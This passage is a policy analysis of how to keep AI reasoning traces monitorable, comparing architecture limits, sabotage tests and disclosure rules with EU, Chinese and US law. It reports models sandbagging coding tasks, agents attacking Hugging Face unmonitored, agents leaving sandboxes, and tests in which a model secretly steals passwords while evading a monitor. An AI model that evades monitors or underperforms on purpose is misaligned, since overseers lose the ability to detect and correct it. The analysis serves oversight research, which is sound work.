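However, a company looking for an excuse to abandon the norm could cite another leading participant instead of a Chinese developer, even if every outside developer endorsed the norm. Measures that make readable traces more useful to the companies that keep them, or less burdensome to maintain, would protect the norm against a departure by anyone. Outsiders alone are therefore unlikely to unravel the norm while participants gain a lot from it themselves, though outsiders could turn one participant's departure into a general collapse.

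A participant that abandons the commitment and blames a rival's open-weight model, such as Kimi K3 or DeepSeek-V4, should be able to show that hidden reasoning gives that model an advantage. Independent researchers can check the claim with their own tests, which they cannot do for a closed model such as Qwen4-Max.

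## Terms of a commitment that outsiders could join and be checked against

A promise to keep reasoning readable reassures competitors only if they can tell whether a company is keeping it. That is hard under the current norm, because the Frontier Model Forum's recommendations let each company weigh monitorability against its other goals. A firmer commitment could limit the architectures that developers train, require their models to pass a test, or require developers to publish what they know. These terms differ in how much they would burden an outside developer such as DeepSeek or ByteDance, and in how easily others could check its compliance.

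### Limiting the architecture

Developers could promise not to train models that reason at length in their internal activations instead of in text. They would first have to agree on a limit, since every transformer does some reasoning that doesn't appear in its text. They could base the limit on opaque serial depth, which counts the steps a model can take without passing through readable text. A commitment might forbid designs like Coconut, whose opaque serial depth grows with every reasoning step it keeps out of text, and cap all other designs at some multiple of a known model's depth.

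Jakub Pachocki gave such a figure when he wrote that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. It is of little use to outsiders because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's design. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggests comparing with an open-weight model instead. If a company published its method and reported a depth of, say, three times that of a particular Qwen model, anyone could at least repeat the calculation for Qwen.

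A developer can apply such a limit before training, when the design is still easy to change. But the limit would be imprecise. A complete ban on looping would rule out Nanbeige's model, which runs its layers twice and was about as monitorable as ordinary models in the Illinois team's tests. An ordinary model could also stay within the limit while its traces became less informative for other reasons, such as training or greater ability. Redwood warns that agents could also pass internal data directly to one another in ways that barely change the measured depth.

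### Requiring a result in sabotage tests

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who co-wrote the position paper by Korbak and colleagues, proposed a different kind of term in an online post, *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* (2026). He starts from the risk reports in which companies argue that their models can't yet carry out sophisticated sabotage without getting caught. That argument depends heavily on reasoning traces, because such sabotage is hard enough that current models need to reason about it in writing, and they are still poor at controlling what they write. Hubinger thinks hidden reasoning and training on the trace are bad almost entirely because they could undermine this argument.

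People who favour those techniques mostly deny that they would. Some think rewarding good reasoning would encourage models to write more of it down. Others expect interpretability research, which tries to read a model's internal numbers, to make up for the loss of the trace. Hubinger points out that tests could settle both claims. He proposes that companies use a model internally only if it can't complete sophisticated sabotage tasks without a monitor catching it, even after researchers have tried hard to bring out its ability. The monitor could use any interpretability method the company uses in practice.

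In a test of this kind, such as SHADE-Arena, the model gets an ordinary main task and a harmful side task that it must carry out unnoticed. For example, it might have to repair a web service while secretly copying users' passwords, with an equally capable model watching. The test measures whether the model could fool the monitor, regardless of whether it would try to by default. If the model succeeds, the company could either improve its monitor or undo the change that made the reasoning trace less useful.

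Hubinger acknowledges that the hardest part is deciding how far to push the model. He would start by training it on similar sabotage tasks and rewarding it for avoiding the monitor, and he expects current models would still fail. He considers this too severe in the long run, and thinks the test should instead reproduce the pressure to evade monitors that the model could realistically have met in its normal training. A company that had applied some pressure to the trace would apply a similar amount in the test. However, outsiders don't know how much pressure a company applied, so they couldn't tell whether its test was hard enough.

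The proposal also sets no pass mark and no limit on false alarms. Without such a limit, a company could pass by using a monitor that flags every session. Even a monitor that catches 100 attempts out of 100 could have a true miss rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence. Hubinger doesn't expect a full ban at first, and suggests that companies might start with a joint statement or a transparency measure.

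### Whether the evidence would come in time

The critic who replied in most detail called the proposal reasonable but preferred a limit on architecture, partly because companies would be testing a finished model, after many people had worked hard on it and the company had strong reasons to use it. Staff would then dispute whether the researchers had pushed the model hard enough and whether the test resembled real work, and the pressure to deploy would bias each decision. Removing the cause of a failed test might mean repeating an expensive training run. The critic expected companies to try a little fine-tuning to "fix" the traces instead, and then to argue about whether it had worked.

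OpenAI's results for Astra show what such a dispute might involve. The company's most sensitive monitor caught nearly all the model's active sabotage, while the first stage of its production monitoring missed nearly all the deliberate failures on coding tasks. Astra might pass under an agreement that counted only active attacks as sabotage, but would probably fail under one that also counted deliberate failure.

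The critic's other main objection was that these tests cover only a few behaviours that researchers already know to look for. Someone reading a trace may notice a problem that nobody had thought to test for. A model could therefore keep passing the tests after its traces had lost much of their value. The critic also mentioned an argument that hidden reasoning could make models more likely to scheme, which a test of ability would not measure.

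Another commenter defended the tests, arguing that a new technique is easier to get removed from the next training run once there is clear evidence that it harms monitoring. The critic agreed that evidence would help but doubted that it would arrive soon enough. Hidden reasoning might have little effect at first but speed up later growth in what models can do without writing out their reasoning. Suppose an ordinary model and a looped one can both solve four-minute problems this way, and that this length doubles every 12 months for ordinary models and every eight for looped ones. After four months, the lengths would be about 5.0 and 5.7 minutes, a difference that a test could easily miss. After two years, they would be 16 and 32 minutes, and by then the company might depend on looping too much to give it up.

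Astra is the closest thing to a real case, and it doesn't support the optimistic view. OpenAI had evidence that monitorability had declined substantially, published it and released the model anyway. But OpenAI had made no promise that it could have broken by getting such test results, and it attributes the decline to other causes.

Commenters also discussed which rule would be easier to enforce. One thought "neuralese" and "training on the trace" were too vague for binding rules, and liked the sabotage test because it would also cover ordinary models that learn to do more without writing out their reasoning. This commenter acknowledged that the test would cap capability unless monitoring and interpretability kept up. Another thought it feasible to ban architectures with unlimited serial depth because they have an exact mathematical definition, but put the chance that they become a problem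 at only about 25%.

A commenter also asked how anyone could trust companies' monitoring after the recent failures at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's monitor wasn't running when its agents attacked Hugging Face, so Hubinger's term would need to require companies to run all their agents' work through the monitor they tested.

The critic suggested combining a required result with a limit on architecture. According to Davies and Bearman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind have made a similar proposal, to preserve transparent architectures through commitments or possibly regulation and to require any developer that moves away from written reasoning to show that monitorability has not suffered. A small early model could still pass this test before slower damage appeared.

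### What companies would publish

The critic also suggested dropping the pass mark. Companies would publish how monitorable their internally used models are, and a third party would approve the methods and see the full results. Because no deployment would depend on the results, companies would have less reason to dispute the methods. They could also include tests that are too unsettled to base a deployment decision on, such as whether auditors notice a fault that a separate team has planted in the model.

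Davies and Bearman have worked out such a list in detail. Their November 2026 report updates a paper that Davies and Oliver Guest wrote for a workshop at ICML, a machine-learning conference. Davies and Guest asked developers to give qualified outsiders access to raw traces and to report four indicators. In the update, Davies and Bearman make access an indicator too and extend it to details of the architecture, because a model can keep writing traces while doing more of its reasoning elsewhere. The table shows the indicators and Davies and Bearman's ratings of the three companies' disclosures up to mid-October.

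| Indicator | What a developer would provide | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Raw traces and relevant architecture details, for qualified outsiders | Partial for all three |
| Naturalness | Average legibility of traces, from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow) | Partial for all three |
| Faithfulness | Tests with planted cues, altered or missing traces, and paraphrased traces | Partial for all three |
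| Detection | Share of harmful acts that evade the monitoring system | Partial for all three |
| Uplift | Monitor's results with actions only, the trace only, and everything | Full for all three |

Davies and Bearman conclude that the full set of indicators is feasible because at least one developer has reported each one. But every company is rated partial on four of the five, so the audit shows only that each indicator is feasible in part. The three "full" ratings for uplift cover different tasks and measures, so readers can't compare them.

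Uplift is the difference between two scores, so a drop in it can have different causes. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of harmful acts from the actions alone and 92% when it also has the trace, an uplift of 12 points. Uplift falls to 4 points if traces get worse and the second score drops to 84%. It also falls to 4 if monitors get better at judging actions and the first score rises to 88%. Outsiders could tell these cases apart only if companies also published both scores. Davies and Bearman also want one scenario in which the trace contains biased reasoning, because a monitor can accept a model's argument that a harmful act is permitted.

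Scoring traces for naturalness could reward the training that the norm warns against. Under the rubric, the score depends on whether someone with the user's language skills could follow the trace unaided. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* notes that some Chinese models reason in a mixture of English and Chinese, which would lose them points with a reader who knows only English. DeepSeek's language reward and its conversational rewriting of early examples would raise R1's score, regardless of their effect on the trace's value as evidence. The faithfulness tests offer some protection, especially because Davies and Bearman ask for scores from before and after post-training, the stages that turn a base model into a finished product.

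The terms leave the choice of tests to developers, so that methods can improve and companies find it harder to train for a particular benchmark. But a developer can then choose questions that suit it. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* (Meek, 2025) scored DeepSeek, Qwen and Claude models from outside and found that the average score depended strongly on the questions and was lowest on the hardest set. A developer outside the commitment that used easy questions could therefore appear to do better than a participant that used hard ones.

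Redwood's proposal concentrates on architecture and reaches further inside the company. It would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public ones of six months earlier, including research prototypes that no customer will ever use. Stopping work on a hard-to-monitor design is cheaper at the prototype stage. Companies would do three things:

- report the spread of opaque serial depth across these models, with outside verification
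- share their evidence on monitorability about every six months, and let outside experts examine the unredacted results and run experiments of their own
- publish a policy stating which architectures they consider risky, what evidence would clear one, and how they trade performance against monitorability

Redwood suggests that verifiers might not need to see the architecture if they could interview employees and give them a way to report false statements. Instead of measuring depth, companies could measure whether a new method disproportionately improves a model's unwritten reasoning. For example, if past models gained one point without a reasoning trace for every two points overall, a method that adds three points without a trace and two overall should attract attention.

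Redwood describes a series of increasingly severe experiments. Researchers would first give the model a simple instruction to complete a harmful side task unnoticed, then optimise the instruction, then fine-tune the model to do this better. This would give a range of results and avoid Hubinger's problem of choosing a single fair level of pressure. Redwood would also study real misbehaviour, checking which important reasoning steps were missing from the trace.

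### What an outsider could check

Publishing a model's weights settles some of these questions without any agreement.

| Claim to check | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| The architecture allows little hidden reasoning | Anyone can inspect it | Only with access, or through staff interviews |
| A monitor catches the model in sabotage tests | Anyone can run tests with their own monitor | Only with access to the model and its raw traces |
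| Traces are legible, faithful and useful to a monitor | Anyone can test this | Only with access to raw traces |
| The developer's own monitoring works | Only with access to its systems | Only with access to its systems |
| No reward depended on what the trace said | Weights don't show this; requires training code and records | Requires training code and records |
| Unreleased models meet the same terms | Only with access | Only with access |

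A limit on architecture would therefore require less new disclosure from DeepSeek than from OpenAI. Anyone who downloads DeepSeek's models can check them without its cooperation, whereas OpenAI would have to admit an auditor or reveal details it considers valuable. Alibaba would face the same difficulty with Qwen4-Max, whose weights it has withheld. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic would generally try to share architecture information with evaluators when it is highly relevant to a risk assessment, but sees a high risk of leaks.

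Hubinger's term suits open-weight developers less well. It governs internal use, which may begin months before a release, so outsiders would learn only afterwards whether the model should have passed. The test result also depends on which monitor is used. If Moonshot's monitor could reliably catch a new Kimi model misbehaving, Moonshot could use it safely in-house, but people who downloaded the model would not get the monitor. An agreement on open releases would have to specify a monitor that users can also obtain, and outsiders could then repeat the test exactly.

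Any developer's training rewards are hard to check. Davies and Bearman scored 21 possible disclosures from 1 to 5 on several criteria. They gave disclosure of pressure on the trace a 5 for informativeness and a 1 for how well outsiders could verify it, and left it off their list. The scores are their own judgements, but the accidents at Anthropic and OpenAI support the low score for verifiability. Staff interviews of the kind Redwood Research suggests would not have uncovered a fault that the staff hadn't noticed. When Redwood criticised Anthropic's accidents, it praised OpenAI for seemingly keeping its traces out of training, and cited how openly OpenAI's models stated an intent to misbehave. OpenAI turned out to have accidentally graded some traces too. Finding such a fault requires someone to inspect the text that the grading software received.

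American companies may soon have auditors who could do this. Signatories of the White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). The milestones CNA lists don't include reasoning traces, so the companies would have to add them to the auditor's task. The accord also leaves out DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, since all six signatories are American (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026).

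### The terms applied to Ouro and DeepSeek-R1

ByteDance's Ouro-2.6B-Thinking runs its 48 layers four times for each token. A ban on looping would exclude it, as would a cap at twice the depth of an ordinary 48-layer model. Anyone could check this in the published files. But users can change the number of loops, so a version that ByteDance limited to two loops would meet the cap on release and exceed it if someone set it to four. A developer could reduce this risk by training the model so that extra loops bring no benefit, but others could still retrain it.

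Ouro would probably pass Hubinger's test, because it is too weak to carry out sophisticated sabotage with or without a monitor. That result would be accurate but would provide almost no evidence about whether looping is safe in a stronger model. Disclosure would be more useful. The Illinois team found that the smaller Ouro model's traces on logic questions were much less informative to a monitor when the model ran eight loops instead of four. If ByteDance had published scores for each loop setting along with the weights, developers considering the design would have had this warning a year earlier.

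DeepSeek-R1 is an ordinary transformer, so it satisfies any reasonable limit on architecture, but DeepSeek applied a harmlessness reward to its reasoning traces. Researchers could run sabotage tests on R1, and a bad result would count against it whatever the cause. A good result wouldn't show that the reward did no damage, because researchers have no earlier version of the model to compare it with.

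Outsiders know about the reward only because DeepSeek described it. A rule that penalised developers for admitting such training would give the next developer a reason not to report it, and nobody could prove the omission from the weights. A disclosure term would work better if it required the evidence needed to judge the training's effect. DeepSeek used its reward models only in the last 400 training steps, so it could save a copy of a future model from just before that point and give it to a few evaluators. They would run the same faithfulness and detection tests on both versions. Publishing the earlier copy would be riskier, since it would lack the final safety training. The comparison would measure what those last steps did to the trace, but the evaluators would still need the training records to rule out rewards at earlier stages.

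## Laws and standards that bind developers who have signed nothing

No agreement obliges DeepSeek to show evaluators its training records for R1 or any later model. But a European Union law covers foreign developers of open-weight models whether or not they agree to it. The EU regulator can demand information about how they trained a model, which outsiders can't get from the weights. China and the United States also have rules for AI developers, but these mostly serve other purposes.

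### Which developers the EU's AI Act covers

The AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, wherever it is based. The provider is usually the company that developed the model and offers it in the EU under its own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat uploading a model to a public site for download in the EU as placing it on the market, even if the download is free. So when Moonshot uploads a Kimi model to Hugging Face, Moonshot is the provider, not Hugging Face. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

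A provider's duties depend mainly on how much computation went into training. A model that generates text normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations. Its provider must document the model, inform businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". The provider must then also notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. The Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk if it is as capable or influential as the most advanced models.

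A common rule of thumb puts the number of training operations at

C = 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D the number of training tokens. A model that uses 50 billion parameters per token and trains on 30 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. Many large models use only a small share of their parameters at a time, so Kimi K3's total of 2.8 trillion doesn't show which side of the line it falls on. ByteDance's looped model Ouro-2.6B is easier to place. Even if its four loops quadruple the computation, it would need about 160 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁵ operations. The small looped models that researchers can download today are therefore very unlikely to face the stricter duties.

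Providers of free and open-source models don't have to keep the technical documentation, supply information to businesses that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the EU. To qualify, they must publish the weights and details of the architecture, and the licence must let anyone use, modify and share the model without payment. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences on DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 should meet the licence condition. It is less clear whether Kimi K2's licence does, because the guidelines allow attribution requirements but not usage restrictions that begin at a certain number of users.

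The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that these exemptions end once a model poses systemic risk. The Act therefore treats the strongest open-weight models much like closed ones. A Chinese developer could avoid this by clearly excluding distribution and use in the EU. If a European company then built the model into a product for the EU market, that company would become the provider.

### What providers have to report about reasoning

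A voluntary code addresses reasoning traces, which the Commission's lists of duties don't mention. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) sets out how the provider of a model with systemic risk can show that it complies with the Act. Before release, a signatory sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report describes the architecture and training method at a high level and explains how they differ from those of the company's earlier models. The AI Office can request a detailed description of the architecture.

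The Model Report must also cover changes that affect how well companies can manage serious risks. The Code's examples include a new architecture that makes models much more capable or efficient, and a chain of thought that is less legible to humans. Constantin (2026) concludes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the Code turns the position paper's request for monitorability reporting into a filing to the AI Office.

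That filing is less specific than the one Korbak and his co-authors wanted, because it doesn't have to include a monitorability score. The Code mentions legibility, but a trace can be easy to read and still uninformative, as when Astra wrote about sunlight on a desk. However, legibility is only an example the Code gives of information about whether safeguards work, so a company that relies on monitoring traces could hardly leave out a large decline in monitorability just because the text was still readable.

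Samwald and colleagues also ask companies to describe the limits of their safeguards, such as when training on examples of bad behaviour makes later instances harder to identify. A harmlessness reward on the trace, like the one DeepSeek used for R1, raises the same concern. Another suggested safeguard, filtering out training data that might lead to unfaithful traces, could backfire if the filter removed only the traces that admit to cheating.

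A signatory must also give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model and to a version with the fewest safeguards, including both versions' chains of thought where available. Models no riskier than one the company has already assessed are exempt. An open-weight developer can provide much of this access by publishing the weights, while a closed developer would have to arrange it specially.

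A developer that hasn't signed the Code must still comply with the Act. The European Commission expects the developer to explain how its own measures comply, for instance by comparing them with the Code's, and warns that the developer may receive more requests for information and for access to its models. If DeepSeek or Alibaba released a model with systemic risk in the EU, it could therefore have to explain how it handles the issues the Code covers.

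These reports would do less to reassure competitors. The AI Office has to protect trade secrets, and signatories publish only a summary, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The AI Office might learn that a Chinese developer had added more loops to its model, while OpenAI and Anthropic would still have to guess.

### How the EU has used its powers

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the AI Office can request documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and impose fines. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for any company with turnover below €500 million, including a small laboratory that gives its models away.

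The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set of questions about safety, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Another set went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published proper summaries of their training data. In October the EU's digital commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told the news agency dpa that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests. dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) doesn't name the Chinese companies or specify whether their requests concerned safety or copyright. Neither article mentions questions about reasoning traces, but the requests show that the Commission is willing to use its powers against Chinese developers.

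The technical documentation has to cover the training process, so the AI Office could ask the developer of a model with systemic risk whether any reward depended on the model's reasoning trace, which can't be determined from open weights. It can fine a company for a false or incomplete answer. A request would not expose a fault the company hadn't noticed, such as OpenAI's accidental grading of traces.

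Developers of models released before the duties took effect in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This later deadline applies to R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. The guidelines also allow for cases where retraining an old model is impossible or disproportionately burdensome, so the Act is unlikely to reverse whatever effect training had on R1's reasoning.

### When someone who modifies a model becomes its provider

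Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The practical test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original's training computation, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

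Very few people who fine-tune models will reach this limit. When a model's size stays the same, computation grows in proportion to the number of training tokens. Someone modifying a model trained on 30 trillion tokens would need to train it on another 10 trillion to reach the limit. A company that fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens of chemistry answers uses about 0.0003% of the original computation. Twist and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on such answers can remove a model's traces completely, so computation is a poor guide to how much a modification affects monitoring.

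The European Commission could argue that removing the reasoning traces of a very capable model significantly changes its systemic risk, regardless of how much computation the modification used. But the guidelines don't discuss this case, and the Commission presents the high computation threshold as a way to spare most people who adapt models from excessive regulation. Even a modifier who does become a provider has to document only the modification and the new training data, unless the original model poses systemic risk. In that case, the modified model also counts as posing systemic risk, and the stricter duties apply.

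### China's rules and drafts

China's binding rules cover generative AI services, synthetic media and recommendation algorithms. Most apply only to providers, according to Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For EU Businesses Using China-Based AI Services*, although a labelling rule that took effect in September 2025 also covers people who post AI-generated content. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee first published in 2024, is non-binding guidance.

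Content rules can make a model's reasoning harder to monitor if regulators apply them to visible reasoning traces, because developers then have a legal reason to train unwanted material out of them. A company that publishes its weights can't instead filter what the model writes on other people's machines.

Standards for open models could be more useful. Homeland Security Newswire reports that China's standards body has begun drafting rules for how developers release open models and others reuse them, and that the planning ministry has tied open-source sharing to compliance systems. A release standard could call for Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot to publish monitorability results with each model, or to recommend a fine-tuning format that preserves the model's reasoning traces. The newswire's account gives no sign that the drafts include either measure.

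The export restrictions that China's Ministry of Commerce proposed in October 2026 would have a more immediate effect. According to Ding and Anderson, the proposed ban covers tools that can attack government networks, military targets or critical infrastructure. Both the ban and the possible limits on "world-leading" models depend on what a model can do, not on whether anyone can follow its reasoning. They could therefore block the export of a strong model that is easy to monitor while allowing that of a weak model with unreadable reasoning.

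If the proposal leads more companies to withhold weights, as Alibaba did with Qwen4-Max, foreign researchers will have fewer Chinese models to test. The proposal would also keep some powerful models away from people who would run them without a monitor. In early November an official at China's top economic planning agency said the country also intended to build security measures into the development process. Rules on training or architecture would fit that aim, but Ding and Anderson don't report any that cover reasoning traces.

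### American laws and the White House accord

The United States regulates frontier developers mainly through state laws. California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. They have to report certain incidents, including a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law doesn't require them to keep reasoning readable, and a Chinese developer could train a very capable model without reaching the threshold.

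On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began rolling out Astra, five sponsors of frontier AI laws in New York, Illinois and California published *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They asked all frontier laboratories to go beyond those laws and negotiate a framework for pacing development that third parties could verify, explaining that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. Their statement concerns the speed of development, but the same verifiers could also check commitments on architecture.

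On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord covers two American developers that had no part in the position paper: xAI and Nvidia, which publishes the open-weight Nemotron models. But it is voluntary, has no Chinese signatories and doesn't include reasoning traces among its known milestones.

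American politicians can influence Chinese developers by controlling access to the American market. Homeland Security Newswire describes months of debate in Washington over whether to ban or restrict Chinese models. A ban might reduce the competitive pressure on American companies to hide more of their models' reasoning. But a ban would give Moonshot no reason to keep Kimi's traces readable, because no improvement would get the model back into the market. Moonshot would have a reason if it could lift a restriction by passing tests or disclosing its training methods.

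### Policies designed to preserve monitorability

None of these instruments was designed to preserve readable reasoning. Delaney and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, discuss policies for that purpose, including voluntary agreements, domestic policy and international agreements. Regardless of how much monitorability burdens developers, they recommend that governments start building the means to verify compliance. They also want outside researchers to look for ways to monitor and control new architectures, in case efforts to preserve current architectures fail.

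*On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, by a co-author of the IAPS report, suggests that a government could require every sufficiently advanced model to have a monitorable chain of thought. It could instead buy only models that score above a certain level for monitorability. A procurement rule would be easier to introduce and would leave other customers free to choose. It would have little direct effect on DeepSeek if the government never buys from DeepSeek, but it would affect an American supplier that sells the government a product built on DeepSeek's weights.

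A government could also require developers to disclose how monitorable their models are without requiring a minimum level. Davies and Bearman argue that this would take little extra work, because developers already publish system cards, and wouldn't limit what they build. The effect may be modest. OpenAI's disclosure about Astra prompted Senator Chris Van Hollen to press the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, over the model, but it didn't stop the release. Davies and Bearman discuss coordination only among American developers, so they don't explain how to include Chinese ones.

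The IAPS co-author argues for an international agreement mainly because of foreign competition. A government that requires monitorable reasoning may fear that research will move abroad or that its own companies will fall behind. In the post, the co-author considers an agreement difficult but possible if the United States and China both conclude that readable reasoning is important for safety and in their interest.

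Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that in September the two governments agreed on a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November. Monitorability would suit these talks fairly well, because companies in both countries have reported agents that cheat or try to leave their sandboxes, and each government could test the other country's open-weight models without special access. Each government would still need inspectors or some other form of verification for closed models.

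A temporary agreement might also do harm. The IAPS co-author worries that if developers kept reasoning readable for a few years and then stopped, they might suddenly apply large amounts of computing power to architectures they had avoided, and capabilities could jump dangerously. But those years would give researchers more time to study models whose reasoning they can still partly follow. The co-author is undecided but still thinks readable reasoning is worth trying to preserve.

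### Whether rules would burden open developers most

An open-weight developer has fewer ways to make a risky model safe, because it can't make people who download the model run a monitor. The Code requires safeguards suited to how a developer distributes its model, including ones that withstand fine-tuning. If Moonshot followed the Code and couldn't reduce the risk to an acceptable level by other means, it would have to withhold the weights. A law requiring reasoning to stay monitorable after others modify a model would be even harder to comply with, and might leave open-weight developers with no lawful way to publish a strong model.

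Reporting rules burden open-weight developers much less, since their releases already reveal the architecture. The Code also asks developers to monitor hidden chains of thought only where the weights aren't public, and the duty to protect weights from theft ends when a developer publishes them. Samwald and colleagues exempt a closed model from that security duty if some open-weight model is more capable.

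Developers below the threshold for systemic risk don't have to file a Model Report, and small and medium-sized companies above it can give less detail. The objection is therefore much stronger against rules that require a certain level of monitorability than against rules that require developers to measure and report it.

### Whether rules can follow a downloaded file

Rules can do much less about weights that people have already downloaded.

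| Instrument | Whom it binds | Reasoning traces | Weights already released |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU; the Code itself binds only signatories | Code covers legibility and evaluators' access, for models with systemic risk | Commission can demand a recall from the market; private copies remain |
| China's rules on AI services | Mainly service providers | No specific rule reported | Would cover a public service that runs them |
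| China's draft export restrictions | Developers in China, if adopted | None reported | Could limit later exports, not copies abroad |
| California's SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations | No duty to keep them readable | No power of recall |
| White House accord | Six American signatories, voluntarily | Not among known milestones | Not covered |

The EU comes closest, because the Commission can demand that a developer recall a model from the market. A recall could stop new downloads and hosted services in the EU, but it wouldn't remove copies already on private machines. The best time to require tests of a model's reasoning traces is therefore before the developer publishes the weights. A regulator could also ask then for a copy of the model saved before the last stage of training.

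After a model's release, rules can still reach organisations that use it for something important, however long ago they downloaded the weights. The EU's requirements for high-risk AI systems will apply from 2 December 2027 under the revised timetable that Help Net Security describes. They apply to finished systems, not to the models inside them, so they could reach a company that builds a high-risk product on a downloaded model. A government that buys a coding agent built on Kimi could ask the supplier for monitoring results from the exact version it sells. Japan, which helped to fund Rakuten AI 3.0, could make future grants depend on comparing a model's reasoning traces before and after fine-tuning.

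These measures won't constrain someone who privately modifies a model to attack other people's systems, because that person has no supplier contract to lose and no reason to report a missing reasoning trace. Governments would have to rely on ordinary criminal law and better defences, as they do for other hacking tools.
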